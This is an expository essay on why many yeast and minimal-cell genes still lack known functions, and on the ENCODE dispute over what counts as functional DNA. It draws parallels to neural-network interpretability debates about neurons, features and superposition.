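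Part of the difficulty comes from how laboratories keep yeast. *Saccharomyces cerevisiae metabolism in ecological context* notes that most knowledge of its metabolism concerns yeast living without other species, in a limited set of conditions. Peña-Castillo and Hughes suggested in 2007 that a complete list of gene functions might require studying yeast more outside the laboratory. Wood and colleagues suspect that many unexplained proteins help yeast deal with pathogens or survive inside insects. Recent discoveries give this some support. Of 140 widely shared fission yeast proteins that biologists explained between 2016 and 2018, 25 work in detoxification, the largest single group, and only one helps to separate chromosomes, a classic subject of laboratory research.

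### Substitutes, second roles and missing relatives

A knockout can also look normal because another gene does the same work. Many yeast genes have a duplicate left over from an ancient copying event. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* compares the 10% of genes whose knockouts have the largest number of strong effects with the 10% whose knockouts have the fewest. The odds of having no duplicate are almost three times as high in the first group, as one would expect if duplicates compensate for each other's loss.

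Researchers' choice of experiments could also produce such differences between genes, so the paper checks them against genetic interactions. Two genes interact when disabling both has an effect that disabling each one alone would not predict. Geneticists have mapped these interactions across almost the whole yeast genome, so the map depends little on which processes researchers prefer to study. Processes whose genes have many interactions also tend to show many strong effects, with a rank correlation of 0.63 (1 would mean identical orderings). This suggests that cells really do tolerate the loss of some genes better than others. But genes for transport within the cell show more effects than their interactions predict, perhaps because researchers have designed more tests for that process.

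Many genes have more than one role, so the share of genes with a known role overstates how much biologists understand. Hibbs, Myers and colleagues (2009), in *Directing Experimental Biology*, used software to predict which yeast genes help to build and pass on mitochondria, the structures that supply much of a cell's energy, then tested the predictions by knocking out the genes. Among predicted genes with no published link to this process, 75 already had a different known role, and 40 of those (53%) passed the test. Another 118 had no known role, and 60 of those (51%) passed. Predicted genes that already had a known role were therefore about as likely to pass as those without one. Some of the passes were probably indirect effects, since 12 of 48 randomly chosen genes (25%) also passed, about half the rate for the predicted genes.

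Second roles do not directly explain the plateau, but they affect how one should read it. A gene counts as known once biologists find its first role, so discovering another adds to biology without raising the percentage of known genes. Hibbs and colleagues found that biologists had identified a first role for nearly 3,000 yeast genes since 1996, but a second for only about 1,700.

The same experiment shows how returns can diminish even in a well-chosen area. In the first round, 67% of 183 predictions passed. Hibbs and colleagues then gave the software the new results and tested its next 52 predictions, of which 33% passed. The researchers suspected they were nearing the limit of what their tests could find.

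Biologists have also assigned roles to many genes by homology, inferring them from related genes in other species rather than from experiments on the species itself. Carme and colleagues report that 2,732 fission yeast genes have a role established in that species, and that curators inferred roles for another 1,687 this way. The method fails when a gene has no relatives, or none that anyone has explained. Peña-Castillo and Hughes found that an unusually large share of the uncharacterised genes in baker's yeast had relatives only in other fungi. Still, only 110 of the 616 unexplained fission yeast genes are unique to that species, and 123 have relatives in humans and other mammals.

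### Research that returns to the same genes

The number of articles about yeast genes kept rising while first reports fell, so yeast biologists had not run out of capacity. Tantoso and colleagues found that 235 genes, fewer than 4% of the total, account for about 45% of the literature, while the 4,760 least-studied genes, about 71% of the total, account for 12%. Wood and colleagues cite a similar estimate from 2011, that 70% of research on human proteins still concerned the 10% known before the genome was sequenced.

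Tantoso and colleagues blame the way institutions fund and judge scientists. A gene takes about seven years from its first mention to accumulate the equivalent of one full publication, and about fifteen to accumulate ten. By then about thirty articles mention the gene, and Tantoso and colleagues estimate that the research has cost at least $8 million. Articles come much more readily after that. A young group leader's grant typically lasts at most five years and is worth a few hundred thousand dollars. Funders also want preliminary results, which hardly exist for an unexplained gene.

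Better tools seem to have helped less than one might expect. The average time from first mention to one full publication is between six and seven years, both for genes first mentioned since 1965 and for the subset first mentioned since 2000. Tantoso and colleagues infer that this early step depends more on ingenuity than on technology. The average time to reach ten publications fell from about 20 years to 14, which they credit to technology. But the averages for genes first mentioned since 2000 include only those that reached the relevant threshold by 2022. Because slower genes are missing, the later steps may have sped up less than the averages suggest, and the first step may even have become slower.

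Research on human genes is concentrated in the same way. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if every protein has the same number of publications and 1 if one protein has them all. The coefficient was 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022. The amount of literature on a protein in 2013 strongly predicted how much it gained over the next nine years, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

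The amount of literature on a protein in 2013 hardly predicted its later gain in recorded knowledge. Phan and colleagues measured knowledge in bits, so that specific GO terms count for more than vague ones. A term adds log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the share of proteins with the term's broader parent terms that also have the term itself. A term that applies to one in eight such proteins therefore adds three bits. "Protein binding" is so common that it adds only 0.15 bits, yet 36% of the proteins with any experimentally recorded molecular activity have only that one. Measured in bits, the gain's correlation with the 2013 literature was 0.11 for molecular activities and 0.05 for biological processes.

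These low correlations could arise even if research on popular proteins is productive. GO has no terms for a protein's part in a disease, and many articles mention a protein only because doctors use it in a test. Curators also take time to record findings. Phan and colleagues found a median delay of four years between publication and annotation, and a quarter of the delays were ten years or longer. The fission yeast database's two curators, with help from the research community, have worked through 68% of the relevant articles. But annotation delays probably explain little of the yeast plateau, because Wood and colleagues report that curators had assessed every gene in both yeasts against the available data.

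Scientists may neglect some genes partly because knocking them out has no visible effect, which makes a publishable result less likely. These genes might take the longest to explain even if more people studied them. Publication counts by themselves can't show whether progress slowed because of neglect or because the remaining genes are harder to study.

### A cell with few spare genes

In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States published a minimal bacterial cell called JCVI-syn3.0. They started with a synthetic version of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium with only 901 genes. They inserted pieces of DNA at random to find out which genes the cells could lose, then built a smaller genome from the rest. It has 438 genes for proteins and 35 for RNA. The cell needs nearly all of them to survive or to grow at a reasonable rate, which means that few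 should have a hidden effect or a substitute.

The researchers still could not assign a specific function to 149 of the genes, or about 31%. They could not place 79 of those in even a broad category (*Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*).

Biologists have since reduced the number of unexplained genes, largely by computer. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, approached the cell as an engineer would, asking what functions it must have and which genes could supply them. Later work with a similar approach pointed to needs that biologists had overlooked, such as disposing of damaged molecules. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, a 2023 review, describes a nearly complete map of the metabolism of a slightly larger version of the cell. Annotation or experiment supports 98% of the enzyme reactions in the map, and researchers have used it to simulate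 the whole cell. While working on the map, they still found 30 essential genes with unknown functions.

In August 2026, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues re-examined 56 proteins that still had no informative annotation after Danchin and Fang's work (*Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*). They searched databases for proteins with similar sequences, or with similar shapes as predicted by the AI program AlphaFold. They found informative similarities for 16, but the search gave no good lead for the other 40. The functions suggested for the 16 are predictions that still need to be tested by experiment, and some are puzzling. Several of the proteins resemble enzymes but lack the parts they would need to work as enzymes. Others resemble components of bacterial immune systems, which a cell in a parasite-free dish shouldn't need.

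Some of these genes may look essential only because of where they are in the genome, since a piece of inserted DNA can disturb neighbouring genes as well as the one it interrupts. Three of the 16 were reclassified as non-essential after later tests.

The minimal cell is evidence that hidden effects and substitutes don't fully explain the plateau. Biologists knew from the start that the cell needed most of its unexplained genes, and ten years later they still can't explain dozens of them. Much of the problem seems to be a lack of related proteins that could give clues to function. About 61% of the 56 unexplained proteins contain no recognisable domain (a segment that recurs in many proteins), compared with 11% of all the cell's proteins. A shortage of effort may matter too, since much of the work has been prediction, and Mushegian and colleagues stress that determining the functions will take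 further experiments.

### Which causes could recur in neural networks?

Hidden effects, substitutes and second roles are properties of the cell, and all three could appear in a neural network. A feature might matter only for inputs that researchers rarely try. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after researchers change many neurons, which looks like a case of substitutes. Testing a neural network is much faster, however, because a researcher can run it on another thousand inputs in moments, while a new yeast screen requires growing thousands of strains.

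The fission yeast curators filled more than a third of their list by inference from related genes. Interpretability researchers can't count on doing the same, because homology has no close counterpart in AI models, except where developers train one model from another. They may have to study each new model largely from scratch.

Interpretability researchers can more easily avoid the causes related to careers and funding. They can have a language model label every feature in a list, including those nobody finds interesting, without needing someone to build a career on each one. But people will still choose which models and behaviours to study closely, and which labels to check by experiment. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have turned towards practical problems, which could concentrate that closer work on parts with an obvious use, much as grants concentrated biologists' work on familiar genes.

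## What does it mean to know what a stretch of DNA does?

Biologists disagree about how much of the human genome they still have to explain, partly because they disagree about what counts as a function. In September 2012 the ENCODE consortium, an international group of laboratories, announced that it had assigned "biochemical functions" to 80% of the genome. Evolutionary biologists replied that the functional share was probably nearer 10%. They mostly accepted the consortium's measurements but objected to its conclusion.

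### How the consortium reached 80.4%

NHGRI launched ENCODE, short for Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, in 2003 to find all the functional parts of the human genome. The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, defined a functional element as a segment of DNA that either encodes a defined product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". A signature is a sign, detectable in an experiment, that something in the cell acts on the DNA. The laboratories looked mainly for four kinds:

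- RNA. Cells copy stretches of DNA into RNA molecules. The laboratories read the RNA in cells and matched it to the genome to see where it came from.
- Histone marks. DNA winds around proteins called histones, to which cells attach small chemical tags. Some tags are typical of active genes and others of silenced regions.
- Open chromatin. Chromatin is DNA together with its packaging proteins. Certain enzymes cut it most easily where the packaging is loose, as it often is at regulatory elements.
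- Bound proteins. An antibody can pull a chosen protein out of the cell along with the DNA it is attached to. The laboratories did this for 119 proteins, mostly transcription factors, which attach to particular short sequences and help to control genes.

The consortium combined 1,640 datasets covering 147 cell types. It counted a base as part of a functional element if any assay found a signature there in any cell type, so adding assays and cell types could only raise the total. The result depends heavily on which signatures one accepts as evidence of function.

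| What counts | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any signature in at least one cell type | 80.4% |
| RNA | 62% |
| Histone marks | 56.1% |
| Any signature except RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| Open chromatin or a bound protein | 19.4% |
| A recognised binding sequence or a protein's "footprint" on the DNA | 8.5% |
| Protein-coding parts of genes | 1.22% |

RNA contributed most to the total, but only 5.5% of the bases found in RNA belonged to known exons, the parts of a gene that remain in the finished RNA. Most were inside genes, largely in introns, which the cell copies into RNA and then cuts out. Excluding RNA and the histone marks that spread over broad regions lowers the total by 36 percentage points.

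The fall from 19.4% to 8.5% is largely due to a difference in resolution. Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014) explain in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* that a transcription factor typically recognises 6 to 15 bases, whereas the assays mark several hundred bases around them.

The consortium considered its percentages underestimates, because it had not tested every cell type or transcription factor. It also reported that comparisons between species suggested natural selection was preserving only 3–8% of the genome. But the larger number got the attention. A news article in *Science* declared a "eulogy for junk DNA", a term the geneticist Susumu Ohno popularised in 1972 for DNA that does nothing useful for the organism carrying it. An editorial in *The Lancet* described the DNA between genes as full of elements that control them.

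### What DNA does and why it is there

In *On causal roles and selected effects*, Doolittle and Brunet (2017) first object to the consortium's logic. Cells copy working genes into RNA, but it doesn't follow that every stretch of DNA they copy is a working gene. Cells are crowded and imprecise, and proteins sometimes attach to DNA without consequence. Kellis and colleagues, who were ENCODE scientists themselves, give the example of the protein GATA1. It must attach to certain regulatory elements for red blood cells to use the right genes, but it also attaches to many other sites where biologists can detect no regulatory activity.

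Doolittle and Brunet's other objection concerns the word "function", which has two established meanings. A part's causal-role function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. Its selected-effect function is the effect for which natural selection kept it. The heart, for example, makes a thumping noise as it pumps blood. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between "Function" and "Effect" in Genome Biology*, point out that the noise is invaluable to a doctor making a diagnosis but is not why animals have hearts. Similarly, certain repeated DNA sequences play a causal role in Huntington's disease, but few people would say that causing it is their function.

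Doolittle and Brunet propose asking three things about any stretch of DNA:

1. Does it have any detectable effect beyond its mere presence?
2. Does that effect now help the organism to survive or reproduce?
3. Did natural selection for that effect put the DNA there or shape its sequence?

DNA has a selected-effect function only if the answer to all three questions is yes. ENCODE's assays addressed the first question. A knockout experiment can address the second if the experimenter measures survival or reproduction. The third requires evidence about evolutionary history.

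The consortium could fairly reply that it stated its definition openly. Doolittle (2018), in *We simply cannot go on being so vague about 'function'*, concedes that neither meaning may be absolutely right, and says that molecular biologists tend to be satisfied with causal roles. The mistake was to think that evidence about one meaning refuted a claim about the other. People who called DNA junk never denied that cells might copy it or that proteins might stick to it.

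ENCODE's criterion was even weaker than causal-role function. A biologist who gives a part a causal role has to name a capacity of the system and say what the part contributes to it, but a signature shows only that something happens at that place. Doolittle and colleagues call consequences with no biological significance "mere effects". One of their examples is the temperature at which DNA's two strands separate, which doesn't matter to most organisms.

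The selected-effect definition has problems too. Evolutionary history is often hard to reconstruct and impossible to prove beyond all doubt. Selection can also favour DNA that does nothing for the organism. Transposable elements are sequences that can copy or move themselves to new places in the genome, and the ones that spread best can be selected even if they don't help their host. They and their decayed remains make up between a half and two thirds of the human genome. A doctor may also care about DNA that influences a disease even if selection never acted on that DNA.

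### Why an onion has more DNA than a person

Another argument for junk DNA compares genome sizes across species. According to *The Case for Junk DNA* (Palazzo and Gregory, 2014), an onion has about 16 billion base pairs, five times as many as a human. A lungfish has about 40 times as many as a human, while a pufferfish has only an eighth as many. Doolittle and Brunet note that the pufferfish still has roughly as many protein-coding genes as we do. Anyone who thinks most DNA is useful has to explain why an onion needs so much more of it than a human, a challenge known as the "onion test".

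Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, answer that some large genomes result from polyploidy, in which a species carries extra full sets of chromosomes. They also point to varying amounts of repetitive DNA whose significance is unknown. Polyploidy does not explain the onion's large genome, because the onion has the ordinary two sets. Palazzo and Gregory add that genome size varies more than fourfold among the onion's close relatives for reasons other than polyploidy.

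The comparison is good evidence that some species carry a great deal of DNA they could do without. It is weaker evidence about humans, whose genome is of average size for a mammal. Doolittle and Brunet consider a "Goldilocks genome", in which lungfish have junk DNA but humans have just the right amount. They think ENCODE could have supported this only by showing that removing the apparent excess reduces fitness. Graur, Zheng and Azevedo (2015), in *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, cite one experiment of that kind, in which researchers deleted about 2.4 million bases from mice. The mice were indistinguishable from their normal littermates in growth, lifespan and reproduction. However, the deletions covered less than a thousandth of the genome, and the researchers chose regions that contained no genes.

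### How many harmful mutations can a population bear?

Some biologists have tried to use the mutation rate to calculate the largest share of the genome that could be functional. If more of the genome is functional, more new mutations are harmful, and selection has to remove them as fast as they arise. In Palazzo and Gregory's simple version of the calculation, each person is born with roughly 70 to 150 new mutations, and statistical estimates suggest that between 2.1 and 10 of them are harmful. If a person has 100 new mutations and 10 are harmful, about 10% of the genome is functional, assuming that every mutation in functional DNA is harmful. If only 40% of mutations in functional DNA are harmful, the same numbers allow a functional share of 25%.

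Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, calculates how many children each person must have, on average, to keep the population from shrinking. Let *n* be the number of functional bases and *u* the chance per generation that a given functional base acquires a harmful mutation. Average fitness, relative to that of someone with no harmful mutations, is then (1 − 2*u*)^*n*. The required number of children is 1/(1 − 2*u*)^*n*, which is very nearly e^(2*un*).

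Graur counts both copies of the genome, 6.114 billion bases in total, so if 80% is functional, *n* is about 4.9 billion. With the lowest plausible value of *u*, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, 2*un* is about 3.9 and each person needs about 50 children. Graur's own figure is 51, or 102 per couple, of whom all but two would have to die or fail to reproduce. With the highest value of *u* in Graur's main calculations, 10⁻⁸, the number of children would exceed the number of stars in the visible universe.

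To find the upper limit, Graur assumes that a population can sustain at most two children per person. Then 2*un* can't exceed the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, which limits *n* to about 870 million bases, or 14% of the genome. One version of Graur's paper gives a limit of 15%. *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*, an announcement from Graur's university, the University of Houston, gives a limit of 25% and a likely share of 10–15%.

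These limits depend on a very low value of *u*, which assumes that only 4% of mutations in functional DNA are harmful. Graur's estimate from experiments on protein-coding genes is 40%. With that figure and the same overall mutation rate, the ceiling falls to 1.4%, less than the share that selection demonstrably preserves. Graur recognises this conflict and concludes that only a small fraction of mutations in functional DNA can be harmful. But the conflict could equally mean that the model is too strict.

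Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, argue that Graur makes the wrong comparison. He compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations, but no such person will ever exist. Suppose that 5% of the genome is functional, *u* is 5 × 10⁻⁹ and each mutation reduces fitness by 1% in someone who inherits it from both parents. The average person then carries about 320 harmful mutations, and the chance of carrying none is about e^(−320). Since selection acts on differences between people who exist, the relevant comparison is between the average person and the fittest person likely to be born.

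In a population of a billion, that person's fitness is about e^(5√(*nus*)) times the average, where *s* is the reduction in fitness from one mutation inherited from both parents. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues also count each pair of matching bases as one site, which halves *n*. If 80% of the genome is functional, their formula gives about 6 times average fitness when *s* is 1%, and about 1.8 times when *s* is 0.1%. For the imaginary person with no harmful mutations, the figure would be about 10¹¹. Six times the average number of surviving children may be implausible, but 1.8 times is ordinary.

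Galeota-Sprung and colleagues show that the mutation argument can't rule out a mostly functional genome without good data on how harmful individual mutations are, though they don't claim that most of the genome is functional. Population genetics has had some success here. According to *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022), early researchers used it to estimate that humans had about 30,000 genes and at most 40,000, at a time when nobody could count them. ENCODE's catalogue lists 20,687 protein-coding genes. But the mutation argument doesn't prove that a functional share of 80% is impossible, so the case for a low share has to rest mainly on other evidence.

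### What evolution has preserved

Much of that evidence comes from conservation. Selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so DNA whose exact sequence matters changes more slowly than DNA whose sequence doesn't. Biologists estimate the functional share by aligning the genomes of many species and measuring how much of the human genome has changed less than a neutral reference, meaning DNA they assume is not under selection.

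The estimates vary with the method. Kellis and colleagues report about 5% from the standard comparison of mammals and 12–15% from methods that correct for some of its blind spots. Studies of variation among living people suggest that selection may be preserving another 4–11% specifically in the human lineage, although Kellis and colleagues call these studies "still weakly powered" and Palazzo and Gregory doubt even the lower figure. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues put the range from comparative studies at 3–15%. The two highest figures, 15% and 11%, may overlap, but even their sum, 26%, is about a third of ENCODE's figure.

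Graur, Zheng, Price and colleagues (2013) argued in *On the Immortality of Television Sets* that if 80% of the genome is functional and selection preserves less than 10%, then at least 70% of the genome must keep its function indefinitely without selection to protect it. This makes no sense under the selected-effect definition, because mutations would gradually destroy any function that depended on the sequence.

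Mattick and Dinger consider the conservation test circular. The neutral reference often consists of old transposable elements, which biologists assume to have no function. If many of these elements do have a function, the reference changes more slowly than truly neutral DNA, and the test underestimates how much DNA selection preserves. They also argue that regulatory DNA can change in sequence much more freely than protein-coding DNA and still function.

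Three regulatory elements near the genes for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, show how the conservation test can miss real functions. Kellis and colleagues describe the first as active and strongly conserved across mammals. The second is also active but is barely conserved. The third helps turn off the fetal form of haemoglobin in adults. Only primates make this switch at that stage, so a comparison across all mammals is unlikely to detect the element.

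The consortium had anticipated this difficulty in 2012 and looked at DNA found only in primates. ENCODE's elements covered 65% of the 104 million non-repetitive bases in this DNA. New genetic variants tended to be rarer among people within those elements than elsewhere, a sign that selection had been removing some of them. This is evidence that some unconserved elements matter. But the test averages over many elements, so selection on a minority of them could produce the same result.

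A conservation test also can't detect DNA that matters only as filler. Graur, Zheng and Azevedo call such DNA "indifferent". An organism needs it, perhaps to keep two genes apart, but almost any sequence would do. Biologists could find it only by removing it or changing its length.

### The consortium's reply

In a 2014 reply to critics, Kellis and colleagues accepted that "there is no universal definition of what constitutes function" and described three kinds of evidence, each with its own weaknesses. Genetic experiments test whether changing the DNA has an effect. Many biologists consider them the gold standard, but they can miss effects for much the same reasons that many yeast knockouts look normal. Conservation can be detected without knowing what the DNA does, so it can't reveal the DNA's function. Biochemical signatures show which cells are involved and what happens there, but they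 may be accidental, or a result of function rather than its cause.

They acknowledged that although ENCODE had by then detected RNA from about 75% of the genome, much of it was scarce. For one large class of RNA, 70% of the covered DNA produced less than about one copy per cell. Some scarce RNA may be important, but they pointed out that preventing every stray copy would be a heavy burden on a cell. DNA with stronger biochemical signatures also tended to be better conserved, so they were most confident that DNA with both was functional. They could not fully explain the gap between biochemical activity and conservation by the limits of their methods, and they acknowledged that a "vast portion" of the genome was biochemically active but appeared to evolve neutrally.

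This was a substantial retreat from the way people had read the 80% figure, though Kellis and colleagues did not withdraw the data behind it. They wrote that the maps were far more important than any interim estimate of the functional share. That is a reasonable defence, because a map of likely regulatory elements is useful even if many of them do nothing. *Genetic effects of sequence-conserved enhancer-like elements on human complex traits* (2024) reports that regions marked by either conservation or biochemical activity account for an outsized share of inherited differences in human traits.

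In a note added as their article went to press, Doolittle and colleagues complained that the reply compared methods without addressing the problem with the concept of function. Combining three kinds of evidence improves an answer only if all three bear on the same question. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* (2015) tried to combine them, using 22 kinds of annotation to give each base a probability of being functional. It classed every base with a probability above one half as functional, which came to 33.3% of the genome. That figure lies between the two camps' estimates, but a different cutoff would have changed it.

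ENCODE's later wording is more careful. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) requires an element to have a product or an activity with a "mechanistic" role in regulation, whereas a reproducible signature alone was previously enough. *Perspectives on ENCODE*, from the same year, describes "candidate" regulatory elements that "may serve functional roles". The consortium had already used the word in 2011, when it promised annotations of "candidate functional elements" in *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)*. The 2012 paper would have been much less open to dispute if it had said that 80% of the genome contained candidates.

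### A random genome as a control

These arguments don't establish how much activity ENCODE's assays would find in DNA that certainly has no function. In 2013 the computational biologist Sean Eddy proposed measuring this by putting a few million bases of random DNA into human cells and running the same assays on it. Evolution could not have given this DNA any function, so whatever activity the assays detected would be the background level. Eddy expected them to detect plenty.

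A particular sequence of eight bases should turn up by chance about once in every 4⁸, or 65,536, positions. A transcription factor that recognises such a sequence should therefore have about 46,000 chance matches on each strand of a genome of 3 billion bases. Palazzo and Gregory also note that cells can start making RNA at random sequences.

Researchers have since run smaller versions of the control. In 2023 Kevin Struhl's laboratory reported on yeast cells carrying an 18,000-base stretch of random DNA. The cells copied it into RNA from many starting points, and that RNA was about as abundant as RNA from ordinary yeast genes. In yeast, then, the presence of RNA is weak evidence that the DNA it was copied from has a function.

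Mammalian cells may behave differently. In 2024 Brendan Camellato, Jef Boeke and colleagues reported putting a 101,000-base stretch of human DNA, written backwards, into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells. Reversing the sequence kept some of its general properties but destroyed its genes and regulatory elements. The yeast cells made RNA from it at many places, while the mouse cells made none and packaged the DNA with histone marks typical of silenced regions.

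The mouse result counts against the idea that mammalian cells copy any DNA they are given into RNA, and so against dismissing all of ENCODE's RNA as background. It also shows a weakness in the 2012 definition, which counted histone marks as signatures whether they were typical of active or silenced DNA. This backwards sequence could therefore have qualified as functional because the cell had silenced it. But the experiment used one stretch of DNA in one type of cell, while ENCODE pooled results from 147 types. Nobody has yet run the experiment Eddy proposed, which would put millions of random bases through the full set of assays in human cells.

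Without a measured background, researchers have to choose their own rules for separating signal from noise. Doolittle describes a 2018 catalogue of RNA from 31 human tissues in which Steven Salzberg's group accepted 116,156 new non-coding RNAs as functional and rejected more than 30 million as noise. Among other rules, the group rejected an RNA if it appeared in fewer than ten of almost 10,000 samples, unless it was abundant in those few. As Doolittle remarks, biologists who expect most RNA to be functional might consider such rules arbitrary.

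### How the definition moves the date

Geneticists have the same difficulty when they count genes of unknown function. In 2004, 20% of yeast genes were unknown by the Yeast Proteome Database's standard, and 30–40% were unknown by the stricter GO criteria. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so the count was 1,200 by the first standard and 1,800 to 2,400 by the second, without any disagreement about experimental results.

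If biologists know only that a gene's protein is a kinase, the gene's function counts as known under a criterion that accepts a molecular activity, but not under one that requires a biological process. Neither kind of GO term by itself establishes a selected-effect function. Doolittle and Brunet cite an essay on GO that argues that even a coherent, regulated system of activities yields only candidates for such functions until biologists connect it to survival and reproduction.

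The choice of criterion can move a forecast by 10 to 20 years. At the 2007 to 2016 pace of about 62 genes a year, biologists starting in 2004 would have finished the 1,200 genes in about 2023 and the 1,800 to 2,400 genes between about 2033 and 2043. That pace is based on a different criterion from either count. Stricter criteria probably slow the work as well as lengthening the list, so the real difference could be larger.

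The range is wider for the human genome. In *The Human Encyclopaedia* (Maher, 2012), Ewan Birney, who coordinated ENCODE's data analysis, estimated that some of the mapping was about half done, but that a deeper account of everything the genome does was probably only 10% finished. ENCODE had then been running for nine years. At the same average rate, biologists would finish that mapping in 2021 and the deeper account in 2093.

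## What does it mean to know what part of a neural network does?

Geneticists argue about which genes have a known function, but they mostly agree on what to count. Interpretability researchers still disagree about what to count. Many moved from neurons to features around 2023, and in late 2026 researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued for returning to neurons.

### From neurons to features and back

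In 2023, neurons looked like a poor place to start interpreting a network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) rated neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which Cammarata says means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

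The leading explanation was superposition. The activity at one point in a network is a list of *n* numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in *n*-dimensional space. Only *n* arrows can all be at right angles to each other, but far more can be nearly at right angles. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, *n* is 2,304. Two random arrows in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A network could therefore represent each concept with its own arrow and store far more than *n* concepts, as long as only a few are active at once. Each neuron would then take part in many concepts, so its firing would look incoherent.

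To recover the arrows, researchers train a sparse autoencoder. It converts the activity **x** into a long list of feature activations *z*ⱼ, most of them zero, and rebuilds **x** as the sum of *z*ⱼ**d**ⱼ, where **d**ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*. In the standard version, training minimises

‖**x** − Σ *z*ⱼ**d**ⱼ‖² + λ Σ |*z*ⱼ|

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum of activations penalises the use of many features. Neither term measures what the network does with its activity, but researchers hoped that an autoencoder could do well on both only by finding the concepts the network uses. Anthropic used this method to split 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

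Superposition was also only one possible explanation for why a neuron responds to unrelated things. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) describes three others. For example, the network might represent concepts as directions that are at right angles to each other but don't line up with individual neurons.

Cammarata now thinks the early evidence came largely from flawed networks and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers found the best-known examples, were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were. Many of the mixtures that remain in other models seem to form as neurons come to respond to more things during training. One neuron responded at first to the letters "iy", later also to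 "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together.

The 90% figure comes from an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Another 7% or so of the neurons had two related jobs, and the auditors did not yet understand 2–4%. These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, one neuron fires strongly for the Titanic, and weakly for sea voyages in general and for steam engines. Cammarata gives them as a rough guide and warns against relying on a single score.

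Weak activations may matter little to the model. Tigges and colleagues studied a newer Qwen mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many blocks of neurons. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's strong firings by which neurons caused them and which neurons they affected. For most neurons, one group mattered far more than any other. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons were as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, which removed one of the main reasons for preferring features.

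*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objected that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-block models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. These results suggest that a complete account of a single prediction will get longer as models grow, even if every neuron has a clear label. They don't contradict the 90% figure, which concerns whether each neuron has a main job.

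The router may also explain some of the apparent tidiness. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already grouped similar tokens. The group has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire tested.

Both sides may be right about different parts of a network. Language models keep a running total, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because compression is more necessary in the stream and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Autoencoders would then still be useful. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components,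 the directions in which activity varies most, explain the image network AlexNet better than its neurons do. However, AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so it lacks the improvements that Cammarata credits.

### Four kinds of evidence about one neuron

For any unit, researchers can ask what activates it, what its activity predicts, what changes when they intervene on it, and whether their explanation holds in new cases. The answers can differ. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active when the model deals with the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and also with the author of the fourth Gospel.

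The text that activates the neuron looks like an incoherent mix of computer security and scripture. The neuron's automated description, which is based on that text, does not mention John.

The neuron's output is easier to interpret. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap translate such vectors into words with the J-lens, a tool that uses the average effect of small changes inside the model on what comes later. In both cases this neuron adds "John", so its activity predicts the name, whichever John the text is about. A researcher counting what neurons do would therefore find two unrelated jobs for this one by examining its inputs, but only one by examining its output.

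The J-lens has its own errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy measurements from some places in a text can corrupt the average, and they offer an improved version that discards most of these measurements. Even a perfect reading would not show that the rest of the network uses the information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from human vision. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

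Researchers can test this more directly by switching off the John neuron and asking the model who wrote the fourth Gospel. The model may well still answer correctly, because its recall of a fact usually depends on many neurons. A fairer measure would be how much the probability of "John" falls.

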